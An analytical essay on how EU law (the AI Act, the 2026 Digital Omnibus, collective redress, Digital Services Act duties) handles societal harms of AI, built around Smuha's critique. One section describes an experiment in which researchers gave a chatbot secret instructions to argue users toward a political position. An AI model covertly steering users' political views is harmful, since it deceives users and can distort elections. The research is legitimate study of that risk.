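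The right to complain is the clearest gain. Article 85 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* as it stood in July 2026) lets "any natural or legal person" complain if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. The complainant need not be a victim or even a user. The two columnists whom the Dutch court turned away in the SyRI case could complain about a similar AI system, and so could an NGO. This right is broader than the one Smuha and her Birmingham colleagues requested in August 2021.

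But it is only a right to complain. The authority must take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures. The Act does not guarantee a decision or give the complainant a way to challenge inaction in court, although national law may. Under the GDPR, a person can go to court if the data protection authority leaves a complaint unanswered for three months. A complainant must also point to a breach of the Act, so a person has no grounds for complaint if a system harms democracy while its provider and deployer follow every rule.

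Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision that significantly affects her. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act, and she must consider that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who is worried about how a deployer makes decisions, but is not affected by one, cannot demand an explanation under this article.

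### Smuha's judgement in 2025

Smuha's (2025) short introduction to the adopted text, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, called the Act "product safety legislation at heart". The EU treats an AI system much like a toy or a lift, which the manufacturer must make safe before selling. This approach is better suited to defects in a product than to damage that arises because thousands of offices use the same working product.

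The chapter with Yeung is harsher. In a part that is mainly hers, Smuha called the references to democracy and the rule of law that Parliament added in 2023 "little more than rhetorical flourishes", because Parliament had kept the proposal's market-based foundations. She and Yeung concluded that these principles would probably remain "primarily aspirational".

That judgement is fair to Recital 5 and most of the preamble, but too harsh on Parliament's and the member states' changes as a whole, since the election entry, the impact assessment and the right to complain all have legal effect. The chapter acknowledges the last two, but its authors doubt that they will achieve much in practice.

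They also doubt the public enforcement that Smuha had praised in 2021. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But most providers of systems on the high-risk list certify their own compliance, and authorities generally step in only afterwards, when they have reason to suspect a problem. A provider may even decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt, as long as it documents its reasons and registers the system.

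The chapter cites Larson and Jordan's comparison of toy safety, which found that recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify themselves, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. This suggests that self-certification lets more unsafe toys reach the market, though frequent recalls may also reflect watchful authorities.

The Act's legal basis helps to explain its narrow focus. The EU adopted the Act mainly under its power to harmonise the internal market, and Smuha questioned in 2021 whether that power could support protection for wider societal interests. The legal basis also makes the gaps harder to repair, because member states generally may not add restrictions on AI unless the Act allows them. Recital 9 leaves room for national laws that pursue public interests "other than those pursued by this Regulation". But Article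 1 now lists democracy among the Act's own aims, so a government might find it harder to use that exception for stricter rules to protect democracy.

### The Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed most of its high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as welfare decisions and election influence, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

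The delay also covers the fundamental rights impact assessment, because Article 27, which requires it, is in one of the three sections that lawmakers postponed. They mention no change to the assessment's required contents in the amendment's recitals. They did not postpone the section that contains the registration duty, but a provider can hardly register a high-risk system before the rules that define one apply. The database will therefore probably contain little about such systems until the end of 2027.

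Providers that exempt their own systems must still register them, but with less information than before. Outsiders can at least see from the entry that a provider has claimed the exemption. National authorities can obtain the reasoning behind the claim on request, but the public cannot.

A provider that put a type of system on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for such systems if they are intended for public authorities, so a welfare office could use an older system for years before the requirements applied to it.

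The amendment also changed Article 5 to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers did not change the harm test for manipulation. The phrase "societal harms" does appear in a new recital, which explains why the Commission should supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

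The right to complain took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026, so anyone can now report a suspected breach of the bans in Article 5. A complaint that a welfare office skipped its impact assessment will have to wait until at least December 2027, because the office has no duty to carry one out before then.

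## Rival answers and the points in dispute

Other writers soon took up Smuha's diagnosis, though not always her three categories. *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023), an LSE blog post by researchers at Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm and credits her with the division. In *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022), the data scientist Rachel Thomas endorsed her criticism of Western legislation and added that people in the West tend to picture harm as one action hurting one person at one moment. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues cited her for examples of harm to society in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), but sorted risks by subject, such as democracy or discrimination.

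Most of the main alternatives to Smuha's remedies come from people working on other problems, not from critics replying to her. They still compete with her proposals, because a legislator who found one of them sufficient would see little need for new public rights.

### Product safety

The EU's own answer was product-safety law. Until 1985, national authorities wrote long technical rules for products, usually because they did not trust manufacturers to protect the public. Since then, under the "New Approach", legislators have set only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. A product that meets the requirements can go on sale anywhere in the EU.

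Regulating AI through product rules has advantages. A supplier can find out what it has to do, and an inspector can check whether it has done it, whereas neither is possible with a duty to respect an undefined "societal interest". Companies also know their own systems better than an official does. If a company follows an official standard, the law presumes that it complies unless someone proves otherwise. Product rules can also help with societal harm indirectly, because they require logs and documentation that an auditor or a court would later need as evidence.

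Smuha and Yeung point out that Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, may exclude much societal harm. It requires providers to consider risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. On one reading, a provider may ignore any risk that no redesign would remove, though the Act's general aims suggest a stricter reading. For example, if two hundred municipalities rely on the same accurate welfare software and their officials stop thinking for themselves, the supplier may have nothing to redesign.

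The public also has little say in the standards, because large companies dominate the committees that write them. The standards bodies charge for copies, so citizens may have to pay to read the rules that protect them.

### Group claims

A second answer is to make it easier for organisations to sue. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets bodies approved by a member state, such as consumer associations, sue companies for breaching any of a long list of EU laws. The AI Act joined that list on 2 August 2026, according to *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm Matheson. The approved body can ask for compensation, an injunction (a court order to stop the practice), or both.

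The injunction is the best argument for this route. The association doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost anything, and the order protects everyone the practice affects, including people who never noticed it or were happy with it. That deals with the threshold problem and much of what Smuha calls the egocentrism problem. The injunction only partly solves the knowledge gap problem, because the association still has to discover the breach.

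Compensation is much harder. Nikiforov's *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap* (2025) examines groups that exist only because an algorithm inferred them, such as people labelled "likely defaulters" or "susceptible to compulsive spending". These people do not know they belong to a group and may drop out of it when the data change, and the company may keep the group's definition secret. Under the GDPR, only identifiable people can claim damages, and the Directive protects only consumers. In a summary for Transformative Private Law, Nikiforov noted that the Directive excludes workers scored by an employer, students ranked for admission and welfare recipients flagged for fraud. It therefore does not cover the people in Smuha's welfare example.

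Nikiforov would include victims in a claim automatically unless they opt out, and would sort them into categories of loss so that a court need not assess each person separately. Courts could also accept online expressions of support as proof that an organisation represents the people it claims to represent, as a Dutch court accepted "likes" on a web page in a case against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce. Nikiforov also wants organisations to have an explicit right to represent groups affected by AI, including groups of non-consumers.

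These reforms would mainly remedy what Smuha calls collective harm, and compensation would not change the result of the hypothetical election. An injunction during the campaign would help far more, but courts can be slow. BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026) found that Dutch courts of first instance took 554 days on average to decide whether a collective action was admissible. A Slovenian court dismissed one at that stage almost four years after a consumer group filed it. Unless a judge granted an urgent interim order, the ruling would come long after the election.

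### Duties to look for systemic risk

The third answer makes the largest companies responsible for addressing risks before there is a victim. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and then reduce them, if necessary by changing the design. In April 2024 the European Commission used these rules against TikTok because it suspected that a scheme rewarding users of the TikTok Lite app was addictive.

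This comes close to what Smuha tentatively proposed for social media in 2021. But the National Board of Trade Sweden sees a weakness in enforcement, because the DSA recognises risks to democratic debate but sets no threshold at which a regulator must act on gradual damage that involves no illegal content.

The AI Act has its own systemic-risk rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It defines systemic risk to include negative effects on "the society as a whole", and this definition, unlike Recital 5's mention of societal harm, is in a binding article. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. Providers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in every case, including harmful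 manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The Code thus addresses Smuha's example of voter manipulation through commitments by the companies that supply the models.

Smuha and Yeung object that the law's category of systemic risk is too narrow. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. They call this threshold rather arbitrary and argue that even traditional systems built from hand-written rules can pose systemic risks. The law also lets providers carry out their own evaluations without an outside auditor.

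The objection about simpler systems is strong. Smuha's other two examples, facial recognition and welfare decisions, usually involve software far below the threshold. The definition also covers only risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", so lowering the threshold would not bring in a crude fraud score that every town hall uses. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 documents and found 13 categories of systemic risk. They concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, like climate change. A duty to examine one model at a time is poorly suited to such risks.

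### Counting the benefits

A fourth group of critics thinks regulators already focus too much on risk. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that the AI Act has no mechanism for assessing benefits to society alongside risks. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment listed six problems for the law to solve. Only one was the danger of missing out on AI's benefits, and the Commission framed it as a matter of global competitiveness.

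The argument for weighing AI's benefits to society as well as its harms is stronger than it may sound to someone worried about harm. A welfare office that uses AI to decide claims in two days instead of four months may serve the rule of law as well as endanger it. A regulator who counts only the wrong decisions could leave people waiting for correct ones. Smuha accepts that AI can benefit society, but she set those benefits aside in her 2021 article.

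Fourie slightly overstates the gap, because the Commission must consider benefits to "society at large" before it adds a use to the high-risk list. He supports the risk-based approach and warns that self-regulation can become a gift to the companies concerned. He proposes that policymakers hold structured discussions about how a system would expand or restrict people's freedom and opportunities. Smuha's published assessments could include a section on benefits, so the two proposals are compatible. They would conflict only if a large benefit could excuse a serious setback to, say, fair elections, and Fourie's framework leaves that judgement to policymakers.

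### Harm from lawful systems

The Swedish trade agency's 2026 analysis, written by Heidi Lund, is closer to Smuha's position. It cites and builds on Smuha's article, so it isn't independent confirmation, but Lund identifies a similar gap through consumer and trade policy.

Lund starts from ordinary products that break no rules. For example, a teenager pauses over a video about dieting, the recommendation system treats the pause as interest, and it shows her more extreme videos while medical advice appears less often. This can happen even if every video is legal. Lund distinguishes between the effects of such systems at scale on the information people receive, on how they interpret it and on what they then do. She compares the problem with chemicals, which the EU first regulated one at a time, until it became clear that people were exposed to many at once.

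Lund and Smuha differ over what to do. The National Board of Trade Sweden proposes no new legislation and wants authorities to make better use of the DSA and the AI Act. But Lund observes that societal risks have "no single regulatory owner" because some authorities supervise products, others supervise platforms, and none has a clear mandate for long-term effects on society. That is a good argument for the monitoring agency that Smuha wanted.

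Lawful systems also raise a difficulty for Smuha's definition, because she counts only wrongful setbacks as harm. An act can be wrongful without being illegal, but if a million recommendations are each harmless and lawful, the definition still requires an explanation of who did wrong. Lund mostly speaks of "risks", which avoids the question.

### Does covert persuasion work?

The first dispute is whether anyone can show and measure societal harm. Voter manipulation is the best test case because researchers can measure opinions. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reported on experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more. But participants in most such studies have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which people seldom do in daily life.

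Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to test AI persuasion under everyday conditions. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks so that they got used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

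Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point move in the opposite direction to a 3.7-point move in the intended one. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

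The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt discussion of it. These few opportunities to persuade do not fully explain the chatbot's small effect, because the estimated effect was still small among people who did receive the arguments. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

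This is evidence against one version of Smuha's example. A company that quietly changes its chatbot's instructions probably can't swing many votes. But she had in mind campaigns that use personal data to find each voter's weak points, which the experiment did not test. A campaign that buys advertisements also doesn't have to wait for voters to bring up politics. Still, Velez and colleagues note that existing research on targeted political messages finds modest effects too, which is a reason for caution about Smuha's claim that such manipulation can become ever more effective.

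The 21-point figure doesn't help Smuha much either. The researchers measured the effect straight after the conversation, so it may fade. Her argument requires a setback that is wrongful as well as large, and changing somebody's mind by open argument is ordinary politics, however well it works.

A small average effect can still decide an election. In the invented election, candidate A has 512,500 supporters and leads B by 25,000 votes. If all of A's supporters use a chatbot that secretly favours B and it converts 1 per cent of them, A's lead shrinks by 10,250 votes and A still wins. If it converts 3.7 per cent, the top of the experiment's range, B wins by about 13,000. Both rates are consistent with the experiment's results, and the researchers accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close race.

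A field experiment during a real campaign could settle much of this if it used personal profiles, recorded how people voted and was large enough to detect a shift of half a percentage point. It would raise ethical problems, so researchers might have to rely on platforms' own records of past campaigns. To test the claim about the rule of law, researchers could follow municipalities that adopt the same welfare software in different years, and compare how often officials overrule it, how often citizens appeal and how often the appeals succeed. If these figures did not worsen after adoption, Smuha's third example would look much weaker.

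### Who acts when nobody can prove an injury?

All the remedies above except compensation can work without an injured claimant, but they differ in who can act. Smuha would let any member of society sue a public authority. The Directive lets approved organisations sue, and the systemic-risk rules leave action to the Commission and the companies.

Individuals are poorly placed to detect covert persuasion by a chatbot, because each user sees only her own conversations and cannot tell whether the company has changed the chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues point out that an outside auditor could repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and notice when its answers became more political. Someone would still need the power to act on the auditor's findings.

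The records of public authorities should show whether public enforcement is enough. A general right to sue would add little if authorities investigate well-supported complaints under the AI Act from people who were not personally affected, and publish the results, but Smuha's case becomes much stronger if they take no action on those complaints. Opponents of letting more people sue fear many weak lawsuits, and comparing countries with generous and strict rules on who can sue would show whether this happens. Such evidence would not fully settle the dispute, because people also disagree about whether a citizen should need a personal stake before holding her government to account.

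### What the EU has power to do

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act relies on the power to regulate the internal market, which easily covers product-safety rules. That power is a weaker basis for rules that govern the public sector or have aims unrelated to the market, and Smuha and Yeung warn that somebody could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul parts of the Act for this reason.

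The Court's rulings on tobacco advertising suggest that lawmakers may pursue a public aim through market law as long as the measure also removes real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. In 2000 the Court annulled a broad EU ban because much of the ban did little for trade between member states, but in 2006 it upheld a narrower one.

Lund argues that systems which steer attention also distort competition, for instance by hiding smaller sellers from customers. Describing the harm this way may help, because it then falls more easily within the EU's powers. But the description leaves out many harms. A biased welfare system, for example, can damage the rule of law without affecting sales. Lund also concedes that there is still little evidence that steering attention has measurable effects on trade.

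Only the Court can settle the legal question, most likely in a challenge to the Act's rules for public authorities. Evidence that national AI laws differ enough to obstruct trade would strengthen the EU's position. Without such evidence, stronger protection for the rule of law might have to come from national parliaments, to the extent the Act allows.

### Rules for AI or rules for everyone

It is unclear why rules on societal harm should apply only to AI. Smuha's own objection to the computing threshold supports broader rules, because if a simple rule-based system can do as much damage as a large model, the type of technology does not reliably indicate the danger.

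The EU already takes the broader approach in its 2024 regulation on political advertising, which governs the transparency and targeting of political messages whether or not the advertiser uses AI. This seems a more sensible starting point for addressing voter manipulation, because a deceptive message harms voters just as much when a human writes it. The National Board of Trade Sweden notes that the regulation does not cover influence outside political advertising, so it would not apply to a chatbot that slipped politics into a conversation about household budgets.

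The case for special rules for AI rests on features that Smuha listed in 2021. AI systems can learn and so behave unpredictably, they work at great speed and scale, and their decisions may be impossible to explain. These features matter more when AI is used in a welfare office than in advertising. An official can spot a wrong rule by reading it in a spreadsheet, but a learned model may have no readable rules to check.

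Researchers could test this directly by giving some offices a learned model and similar offices a simple published formula, with the same errors planted in both. If officials caught the errors equally often, the law should regulate automated decisions of every kind. If they caught far fewer in the learned model, learned models would deserve their own rules.
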